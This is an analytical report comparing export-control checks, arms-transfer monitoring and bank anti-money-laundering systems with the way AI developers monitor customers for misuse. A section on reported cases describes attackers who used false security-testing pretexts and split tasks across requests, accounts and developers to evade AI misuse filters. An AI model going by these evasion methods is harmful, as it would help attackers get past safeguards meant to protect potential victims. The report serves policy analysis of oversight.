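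The auditors found problems starting with how BIS chose shipments to check. BIS has a written guide to choosing them, but most of the eight specialists did not mention using it, and one was not familiar with it. One specialist looked at shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. None of the specialists did a risk assessment or recorded why they had chosen particular shipments. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using filters and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". The case system could not combine data from different sources or suggest shipments to check, because its designers had built it to track investigations.

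The auditors then examined the files of all 132 checks with bad results and 25 with favorable ones. In 111 of these 157 files, or 71 percent, specialists had left out shipping records or evidence from the visit. The specialists later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report. The 71 percent may not apply to all 676 checks, since the auditors deliberately chose so many with bad results. But BIS would most need the evidence for checks with bad results, and supervisors had sometimes decided the ratings without seeing it.

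Follow-up was also poor. Specialists had not opened an investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. For the 94 unverified checks, they added the company to the watch list promptly in 26 cases, more than 60 days late in 53, and not at all in 15. The longest delay was 706 days, and 19 of the additions came only after the auditors asked. One company, supposedly in Hong Kong, did not respond and turned out to have no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

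BIS had known about some of these weaknesses since at least 2020, when a Commerce OIG audit found that specialists chose shipments inconsistently. BIS agreed to write procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter data in the case system but not how to find a risky shipment.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the 2026 audit. It objected when the auditors compared the number of checks with total exports, because most exports are outside its authority or pose no threat. It also argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent had bad results.

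The first objection is fair, but the second is much weaker. The 20 percent combines 38 checks that found signs of a violation with 94 that were inconclusive. Specialists also choose to visit buyers who look suspicious, so a high rate of bad results is weak evidence about the buyers they didn't visit.

BIS refused to estimate how many risky shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would lead officers to rush. That danger is real, but the auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks. Without an estimate, it is hard to know whether 1,840 checks a year are enough.

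### The audit of checks on China and Hong Kong

A second report from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
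| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 0.0054% |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 0.0041% |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 0.0031% |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 0.0125% |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 0.0097% |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 million | 0.0069% |

BIS therefore approved about one verification for every 14,600 exports. The number of verifications it approved nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began just before BIS announced its policy on governments that block checks. The policy may have helped, although BIS was also looking harder at goods that might reach Russia through Hong Kong.

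BIS had left 99 of the 642 verifications open in its case system for months or years. For 23 of them, nobody had made the visit. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million, and BIS had their descriptions removed from the published audit.

Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS gives specialists 10 days to do this after a favorable result and five after an unfavorable one, yet half of the 76 had been waiting more than a year. In five cases specialists had failed to open an investigative lead when they should have, and in 13 the watch list was missing a Chinese party that belonged on it. Staff in Washington could therefore have reviewed a buyer's next application without knowing that an officer had found a problem in Shenzhen.

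BIS managers did not know about the 99 open verifications until the auditors told them. The case system could not send reminders when checks were overdue, so supervisors had to look through the files one by one. BIS agreed to monitor the checks more closely, but it disputed the auditors' conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, because checks are only one part of enforcement. It had closed the other 543 verifications, 85 percent of the total. The audit is therefore strong evidence of careless follow-up, but it does not show that most visits never took place.

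### The chance of checking a diverted shipment

Suppose a smuggling network diverts 100 shipments, and BIS chooses which exports to check completely at random, at the fiscal 2024 rate for China and Hong Kong. Each shipment has a 0.0097 percent chance of a check, or 0.000097 as a fraction. The chance that all 100 escape is (1 − 0.000097) multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance of at least one check is whatever remains:

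1 − (1 − 0.000097)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0097, or about 1 percent

Now suppose the specialists are 100 times better than chance at choosing diverted shipments. Each one then has a 0.97 percent chance of a check:

1 − (1 − 0.0097)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62, or about 62 percent

| Diverted shipments | Chance of at least one check, random choice | Chance of at least one check, targeting 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
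| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 9% | More than 99.9% |

Doing 100 times better than chance is easier than it sounds, because the export totals include every kind of product and most are not sensitive. If only one shipment in 100 were sensitive, a specialist who chose at random among the sensitive shipments would already do 100 times better than chance. BIS therefore has a point when it objects to comparisons with all exports, which make its checks look far weaker than they are. But even with targeting that good, a small-time smuggler with 10 shipments would have a 91 percent chance of avoiding a check.

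These calculations treat each shipment as if it were selected for a check independently, but an officer who visits a company can ask about everything it has bought. If all 100 shipments went to one company, a single visit might expose them all, while a network that used 100 companies would be much harder to uncover. The calculations also treat every check of a diverted shipment as exposing the diversion, although a buyer who knows the date of the visit may be able to deceive the officer. If a visit exposes diversion only half the time, the 62 percent falls to about 39 percent.

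Even a successful check usually comes too late for most of the goods. If smugglers diverted 100 shipments, BIS would expect to check about one of them, even with the better targeting, and the other 99 might already have reached the wrong user. The main benefit of a check is that BIS can stop the next shipment, but only if somebody puts the buyer on a list, so the late follow-up in both audits is more serious than it might seem. The calculations also don't show how many shipments smugglers divert, because nobody can work that out from checks on buyers who already looked suspicious.

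### Checks on exported weapons

The State Department's Blue Lantern program checks private arms sales before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery. It is much smaller than the BIS program. The department started checks on 292 export authorizations or requests in fiscal year 2024 and on just over 390 in fiscal 2025, in 82 countries. It closed 341 cases in 2024, and 123 of them (36 percent) were unfavorable. In 2025 it closed slightly more than 350, and 27 percent were unfavorable.

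| Leading causes of unfavorable results | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information about the foreign party, or doubts about its reliability | 27 | 29 |
| Party not named on the license | 22 | Not listed |
| Officials could not confirm the order or the arrival of the goods | 10 | 20 |
| No secure storage | 11 | 5 |
| Unauthorized re-export or transfer | 4 | Not listed |
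| Officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 | 9 |

The causes for 2025 add up to 118 for roughly 95 unfavorable cases, so some cases must have had more than one cause. Blue Lantern's unfavorable category includes many cases that BIS would call unverified, such as companies that refuse to cooperate. Only four of the 2024 cases involved an unauthorized re-export or transfer. Officials encountered refusals, missing records or companies with bad reputations much more often than they caught someone passing weapons on.

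The fall from 36 to 27 percent may reflect a change in which buyers officials chose to check, so it does not show that buyers became more honest. Regional rates vary even more. The unfavorable rate in South and Central Asia rose from about 17 to 50 percent, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of the checks started in 2025, or about 16, so a few cases can change its rate sharply.

When the US government itself supplies weapons to another government, the Defense Department monitors them through a separate program, Golden Sentry. For the most sensitive items, officials count the stock by serial number every year and inspect the storage site. One official told GAO's auditors about checking the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examining the missile for tampering. In dangerous places, the foreign government may count the weapons itself and report the result.

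The Defense Department passes possible violations to the State Department, which is supposed to investigate them. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Defense Department's tracker listed 158 incidents in February 2025. For 76 of them, the tracker contained nothing about the status or findings of a State Department investigation, although 43 of these were marked as closed. In one closed case, an adversary had reportedly obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker included the missile's serial number, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated.

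When GAO asked the State Department for documents on 12 selected incidents, the department could document findings or actions for only two. Department officials said they looked into every incident they heard about, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody investigated. US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 governments while the incidents were under investigation. The department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including clearer instructions for investigating incidents.

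GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's monitoring was not designed to detect use for unauthorized purposes. An official who counts helicopters can tell whether any are missing, but not how they have been used.

### Chips that report where they are

An officer's visit shows where an item was on one day. An advanced AI chip could report its location repeatedly without anyone having to travel. In one method, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, or *ping*, and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key that identifies it. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the ping must be less than about 1,500 kilometers from the server. Someone could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed it up. Pings from several servers can narrow the area further.

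The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to verify the chips' location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and pings as the bill's options for doing so. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment, so this is one supporter's account of a conversation. The account is still hard to dismiss because it concerns what the main manufacturer thinks it can build.

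The bill might not lead to pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism. The department could choose "periodic on-site audits or inventories", a phrase that doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the bill's wording supports the criticism. If Commerce chose scheduled audits, the new system would have the same problem with advance notice as the old one.

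As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, but Congress may soon pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the measures needed and that congressional leaders might release the text within days.

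Pings would be a good substitute for the part of a visit in which an officer confirms that the goods are still there. They could cover every chip instead of a tiny sample, and a chip that responded from the wrong country would be strong evidence of diversion. A chip that stopped responding would be harder to interpret, because it might be broken, in storage or in a data center kept offline. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, which is why BIS wrote separate rules on remote access.

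### Checking what customers do with an AI model

A developer that hosts its own model can log every request and answer, and use software to search the logs for signs of misuse. It can do this without a foreign government's permission and without telling the customer. Checks on hosted models therefore need not be as rare as those in export control, which cover one shipment in 10,000. However, a developer cannot see how people use weights it has published.

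Some hosted use leaves less to inspect, because certain organizations are exempt from data retention and requests sent through another business's software may not show who made them. Even a complete log covers only what happens on the developer's computers. Suppose a security tester asks a model to write code that breaks into a hospital's appointment system. The log would contain her request, what she said about the hospital's permission and the model's full answer, but the developer couldn't tell from it whether she ran the code against that hospital or another one, or gave it to a friend who sells stolen medical records.

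This problem is worse for code than for goods, because code can be copied. An officer who sees the weather radar at the airport knows that it is not guiding missiles somewhere else. Attack code, however, can be in the tester's files and on a criminal's laptop at the same time. A developer could visit the tester's office, find everything in order and still not know whether she had passed the code on.

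The developer would learn more by checking the results of the work. It could choose one of the tester's past projects and ask the hospital whether she delivered her report, or ask a software company whether she told it about a flaw the model helped her find. It could require these checks before renewing the highest levels of access. They would expose a customer who had invented the client or never reported anything, but they would not rule out a secret second use of the same code.

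Some of these checks should be random, even though targeted ones will probably catch more offenders per visit. If a developer carefully examined 300 customers chosen at random and found no misuse, it could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all its customers were misusing the model in ways the examination could detect. If it examined only 50, it could have the same confidence only that the figure was below about 6 percent. BIS cannot make such an estimate from its checks because it chooses buyers who already look suspicious.

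Unfinished checks could easily recur in AI vetting. They happened mainly because specialists were busy or left their jobs, the software sent no reminders, and supervisors did not look, rather than because of foreign governments or distant warehouses. A developer with thousands of flagged conversations and a small review team could end up with the same backlog. Unlike BIS, the developer can have its software suspend a customer's special access if a review is still open after a set number of days. That would put pressure on the developer to finish reviews, but it would also lock out honest customers whenever the reviewers fell behind, so it makes most sense for the few customers with the most dangerous access.

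## Monitoring accounts and reporting suspicion

After approving customers, banks monitor them on a far larger scale than export officials do. They need software to flag the few payments a person should examine, and most of the payments it flags are legitimate.

### From alert to report

The bank expects the bakery in the earlier example to deposit a few thousand dollars a week and do no foreign business. One day the bakery receives five wires from abroad, totaling $60,000, and sends nearly all the money to another company within two days.

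The bank's software compares payments with a set of rules, which banks call *scenarios*. One scenario might flag money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. Some banks also use statistical models that score how unusual an account's activity is for that customer or that type of business. A match or a high score produces an alert. Staff can also report concerns. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, lists employee referrals alongside manual and automated systems. For example, a teller may notice a customer reading answers off a phone, which payment records would not show.

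An analyst then reviews the alert. If she learns that the bakery's owner is buying ovens for a cousin's shop abroad, and the invoices match, she can close the alert. Otherwise she opens a case, and the bank looks at the owners, their other accounts and any earlier alerts. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN's Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*, FinCEN's estimate of the work behind these reports left out running the software, reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, because FinCEN did not have enough information about those stages.

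A bank must file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also file if the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, and it can find no reasonable explanation. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

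The report goes to the country's *financial intelligence unit*, an agency that collects such reports, analyzes them and passes them to investigators. In the United States this is FinCEN. Police forces, regulators and security agencies can also search its database directly.

The bank must not tell the customer about the report, because a launderer who heard of it could move the money or destroy records. The secrecy is hard on customers whom the bank wrongly suspects, because they can't correct a report they don't know about.

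Banks also file a *currency transaction report* whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Some customers break up a large sum to stay under this threshold, which is called *structuring* and is a crime even if the money came from a legal source. Banks therefore have to add up each customer's cash transactions for the day.

### How many reports investigators use

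American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day, and half a million more than in 2022.

There is no official count of the alerts that lead to suspicious activity reports. The best figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 banks by a group that represents large banks. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. The ratio is approximate because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from an employee. Banks that kept track said law enforcement asked follow-up questions about a median of 4 percent of their reports. A bank with both rates would file 400 reports and receive 16 inquiries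 for every 10,000 alerts.

These figures are old, and the group that collected them wants lighter rules. The second figure also understates how much investigators use the reports, since they can read one without contacting the bank. Investigators and other authorized users ran almost 64 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025, though a search may turn up nothing helpful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reports that GAO found law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect their cases. We therefore don't know what share of the 4.8 million was useful.

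The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) report that 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank or similar filing on the main subject. Only 11.7 percent of cases began with a filing, so for the IRS, filings mostly add to cases that started some other way. About nine in ten of the cases that began with a filing began with a suspicious activity report.

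*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) concludes that the reporting system does not work. Anthony argues that if a report is mainly useful once investigators have a suspect, they could get a warrant for the records instead. His count of about 275 investigations covers only the IRS, and it is slightly low, since his own estimate of 2,631 new IRS cases implies about 308. His argument about warrants is stronger, but investigators need to know which bank to serve with a warrant, and the cases that did begin with a filing, more than one in ten, might never have begun without it.

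### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 accounts, and the holders of 10 of them misuse them. Its detector catches 90 percent of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

0.90 × 10 = 9

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

The company now has about 1,009 flagged accounts, and 9 of them are real cases, so a flagged customer is still more than 99 percent likely to be innocent. If the company closed every flagged account, it would turn away about 111 legitimate customers for each real case it stopped.

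A second source of evidence can change this a great deal. Suppose the company also checks each flagged account in a way unrelated to the first detector, such as by asking the customer's supposed client whether they have heard of the customer. Suppose 80 percent of the real cases and 2 percent of the innocent ones fail this check.

| | Misused accounts | Legitimate accounts | Share misused |
|---|---|---|---|
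| All accounts | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Bad result on the second check too | 7.2 | About 20 | 26% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The starting odds that an account is misused are about 1 to 10,000. The detector is 90 times as likely to flag a misused account as a legitimate one (90 percent against 1 percent), which raises the odds to 90 to 10,000, or about 1 to 111. The second check is 40 times as likely to come back bad for a misused account (80 percent against 2 percent), which raises the odds to 40 to 111, a probability of about 26 percent.

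If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each account, the first list takes 336 hours and the second takes nine. But with the second list, the company misses nearly three of the 10 misused accounts instead of one. It could miss fewer by using the second check to decide which accounts to review first, while keeping the others on the list.

The multiplication only works if the two sources make different mistakes. A second AI classifier that reads the same conversation will probably wrongly flag the same innocent question about malware, and if it flags exactly the same accounts as the first, its flags add no information. A phone call to the client is much better evidence because the client's answer doesn't depend on how the customer worded the question.

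### TD Bank

A company can also reduce its alerts by monitoring fewer transactions. TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate monitoring program. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank's automated monitoring excluded most check transactions and all domestic payments over the network that carries wages and bills. As a result, 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024.

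Nearly all of that was ordinary money. But the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One network brought in over $470 million, largely as cash deposits into accounts in other people's names, and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. A jewelry business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. With help from five employees, the third network deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from ATMs in Colombia.

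The $670 million equals about one dollar in every 27,000 that the bank did not monitor. The comparison is rough, because prosecutors may not have found every network and some of this money may have passed through the monitored 8 percent. Still, it shows that the money laundering a bank's software has to find is rare.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes the failures in much more detail, though TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the parts that go beyond its guilty plea. According to FinCEN, staff proposed a scenario for the wage-and-bill network in 2012, and a senior manager rejected it. When the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it relied on existing scenarios. One of them, designed for wires, produced an alert only if transfers reached $10,000 within five business days, while Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 a month.

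One bank customer described itself as a heating and air-conditioning company with sales of at most $500,000 a year, but it moved over $3.5 million in nine months. It paid for hundreds of plane tickets and hundreds of visa services, which FinCEN considered clear signs of human trafficking. The bank had a profile of the company's expected activity, and comparing it with the payments would have exposed the company, but the bank did not do this until law enforcement asked.

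The bank also avoided changes that would create work. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. At one point, managers approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if they did not increase false alarms, so staff could take countries off the list but not add any. In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to include Zelle in certain terrorist-financing scenarios because it would have produced too many alerts.

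An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, and fewer people would be able to notice. It can halve its alerts by raising the score at which a classifier flags a conversation, and no one outside the company will see the change. TD Bank at least had examiners who could ask which payments its software covered, although they took years to find out. Developers could publish the share of their traffic that they monitor, including traffic through cloud platforms and other businesses' software.

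### Defensive reports and the reforms

Most banks instead have an incentive to report too much. They may face a penalty for failing to report a launderer, but they usually suffer nothing for reporting an innocent customer, who never finds out. Lawyers call the resulting reports *defensive* because banks file them to protect themselves.

In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), Court told Congress on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute that this produces many reports of little value. He objected especially to the duty to report transactions with no apparent lawful purpose, because a bank has to file a report whenever it can't work out why a customer made a payment. He also said that examiners had criticized one bank for poor paperwork on the same investigations that law enforcement had praised. Court speaks for the companies that bear the cost, but his account of the incentive is hard to dispute.

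Defensive reports do some harm even if nobody acts on them, because they make useful reports harder to find and can count against a customer later. TD Bank's procedures were to consider closing an account after a certain number of reports, so reports that an analyst filed only out of caution could eventually lead the bank to close it.

Raising the dollar limits would help only a little. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, doubling them would have cut currency transaction reports by 65 percent in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21 percent. Most suspicious activity reports involve larger sums, and the bank has to judge whether the activity is suspicious.

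FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with the US bank regulators, says that a cash deposit near $10,000 is not suspicious by itself. It also says that banks need not review a customer again every 90 days after filing a report, or document why they decided against filing one. These answers leave the law unchanged but correct habits that banks had come to treat as legal requirements.

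In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rule that would let banks put more effort into serious risks and less into minor ones. Morrison Foerster (2026) reads it as a signal that regulators should concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of technical errors. The rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. It was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

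TD Bank is a good test of the proposal. When a regulator found that the bank was not monitoring wage and bill payments, the bank replied that it had rated them low-risk. It later could not find any document containing that analysis. A bank with a real analysis should be free to act on it, and Court is right that examiners should not punish every missed transaction. But an examiner who accepted "low-risk" without asking for evidence would have missed most of what went wrong at TD Bank.

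From July 2027, an EU regulation will require banks to report suspicions whatever the amount, and the ban on telling customers about a report will have the same wording in every member state. A new EU authority in Frankfurt is drawing up common reporting forms and will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest cross-border institutions from 2028. Common forms should help investigators combine reports from several countries, but they do not reduce a bank's incentive to file too many.

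### What AI developers have caught

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports of misuse they have found. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. After noticing the activity in mid-September, the company investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, and warned the victims and the authorities.

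Ten days is short compared with the year that some of TD Bank's alerts waited, but it covers only the investigation. The delay between the first misuse and the first alarm is more important, and companies seldom publish it. In August 2025 Anthropic described another case, in which an attacker had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The same report covered a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Monitoring detected the attackers in these cases, but only after Claude had given them a good deal of help.

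The attackers in the November case told the model that they were testing security for a legitimate firm, and split their work into small tasks that looked harmless separately. The false explanation is equivalent to a false end-use statement in export control. Splitting the work resembles structuring, in which a bank customer makes several small deposits to avoid a rule about large ones, and it defeats a filter that judges each request alone for the same reason.

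Attackers can also divide a task among several accounts. In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each account for a single conversation, made one improvement to the code, and then abandoned it for another account. OpenAI could still link the accounts afterwards. An AI company may be able to link accounts that share a payment method, a device or pieces of the same program, just as a bank adds up one customer's cash deposits at several branches.

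Monitoring is harder at scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the replies. Anthropic found the pattern only after it had sent many of the replies. Some of the traffic came through services that resell access, which hide the real customer behind the reseller's account.

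No developer can solve the problem alone if the attacker uses several companies' models. Suppose a harmful project takes ten related requests, and each developer's software raises an alert when one customer sends four of them. An attacker who sends two requests to each of five developers never triggers an alert, although any of the five would have caught the project if it had received all ten requests. Better software at one company would help only if it could recognize the project from two requests, but a rule that sensitive would also flag many students and security testers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that some operators were already using its models together with other companies' models.

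These reports are weak evidence about how often monitoring fails, because each company chooses which cases to publish and can't describe the ones it missed. They also leave out the number of alerts, the share that a person reviewed and the usual delay before the first alert. Banks don't publish all of this either, but the survey of 19 banks allows an estimate. AI developers could publish the same figures without naming a customer or explaining how their detectors work.

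### What companies may tell each other

Since 2001, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has let registered American financial institutions share information with each other about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism, and has protected them from lawsuits for doing so. They may discuss the underlying payments, but not whether any of them has filed a suspicious activity report.

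More than 7,200 institutions were registered in fiscal 2025, and about 65,500 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) gives about 6,100 institutions and 48,200 reports for the year before. The system is growing, but the reports that mentioned sharing in 2025 were still little more than 1 percent of all suspicious activity reports. The number of institutions that mentioned sharing in their reports stayed at about 1,690, so most registered institutions apparently make little use of it.

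Section 314(a) works in the other direction. An investigator with credible evidence against someone can ask FinCEN to send the name to thousands of institutions, which search their records for it. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests naming 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 matches, about nine per name. With all the matches, an investigator can spot a launderer who has spread money over several banks and may look ordinary at each of them.

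AI developers have nothing so well defined. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in models. The agreement helps a company recognize a method of attack, but gives it no system for asking competitors about a particular customer.

A 2015 US law protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious server, provided they remove personal details unrelated to the threat. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. The law also fits hacking much better than biology, because a developer worried about someone's questions on viruses may have only the questions to report, with no technical signs of an attack.

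Online services must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, but for most other misuse an AI developer has no equivalent of FinCEN to which it must report a suspicious customer. It can call the police or a security agency, but a 1986 law restricts what companies that store people's communications may reveal about the contents, with exceptions that include emergencies in which someone could die or be seriously injured. Courts have not settled how far this law covers conversations with an AI model, so a cautious company may wait to report until a danger is obvious.

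A narrow version of 314(b) for AI would fill much of this gap. It could let developers share specified facts about suspected cyberattacks or biological weapons work, protect them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith, and forbid them to use the information commercially. A 314(a) equivalent could let an investigator ask several developers about one suspect.

Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one developer wrongly bans a biologist and four others copy the ban, she loses access to all five companies' models. The first developer might then take the other four bans as confirmation, although all five rest on the same error. Companies should therefore share the facts that worried them, such as a false client reference, and let each recipient decide for itself.

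### Privacy and customer-held records

Monitoring accounts requires companies to watch people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Anthony objects to bank reports because they give the government millions of private records without a warrant. The objection is stronger for AI because a bank statement shows that someone paid a clinic, while a conversation with a model may contain the diagnosis, the person's fears about it and a draft of the letter to their employer. Businesses worry about trade secrets, and a security firm's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems, which would be valuable to a thief.

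Anthropic's main answer for organizations is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned system in which customers store their own conversation records. The developer could still run automatic checks while the model is answering, but would ask for the stored record only when it had a reason. This would avoid keeping every customer's conversations in one place, where employees, hackers or courts could get access to them.

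Having customers keep the records is a good reply to the worry about a central store, but it makes investigation harder. A guilty customer would hold the evidence and might delete it. Asking to see the record could also warn the customer, which the bank rule against tipping off is meant to prevent. The developer could reduce the first problem by keeping a *hash* of each conversation, a short code computed from the text. The hash does not reveal the text, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The customer could still destroy the record, but the developer could suspend access if it went missing.

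Customer-held storage is least helpful against tasks divided among several accounts. To discover that three accounts are working on one piece of malware, a developer has to compare their conversations, and it can't easily do that if each customer stores its own. Customer-held storage therefore suits a large hospital or bank whose identity the developer has checked thoroughly. When an unfamiliar customer wants the most dangerous capabilities, the developer has a much better case for keeping the record itself, with a fixed date for deleting it and a log of every employee who opens it.

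## Diversion through resellers, subsidiaries and other intermediaries

The checks described so far mostly cover whoever deals directly with the supplier. If that customer passes the product on, even a thorough check may miss the party that ends up with it.

Suppose the radar manufacturer sells through a distributor that has supplied airports for 20 years. The manufacturer screens the distributor and correctly finds nothing wrong. The distributor sells a radar to an installation firm, which sells it to a trading company, which is buying for a missile builder. Each seller knows only its own customer. The distributor may have promised not to resell to certain countries, but it can enforce that restriction only on the installation firm.

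### Common patterns of diversion

Commerce OIG defines *transshipment* as the transfer of goods from their country of origin to their destination through another country. It is usually legal, and a large share of world trade passes through hubs such as Singapore and Dubai. It becomes diversion when the papers list the intermediate country as the final destination but the goods go on to a forbidden one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes one such case, in which the three defendants allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company for illegal shipment to China through Thailand.

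A *front company* poses as the end user. It may have real staff, a warehouse and a bank account, and its owners may be who they claim to be. Ownership tests will then find nothing wrong, because the company lies only about who will use the goods.

Goods can be diverted without anyone early in the supply chain lying. A distributor of small electronic parts may sell from stock to thousands of customers, some of whom are distributors too. The manufacturer may know how many chips it sold to the distributor but not where any particular chip went. Within a corporate group, a subsidiary can hand goods to a sister company without a sale, which leaves no new contract or payment for anyone to examine.

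### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker, in what BIS calls the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior vice president and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker and contractor. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

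The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, to order servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, shipped to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a license.

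Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. BIS says the defendants conspired to export all of them to China. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

Company-1 was the stated end user. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff held some shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

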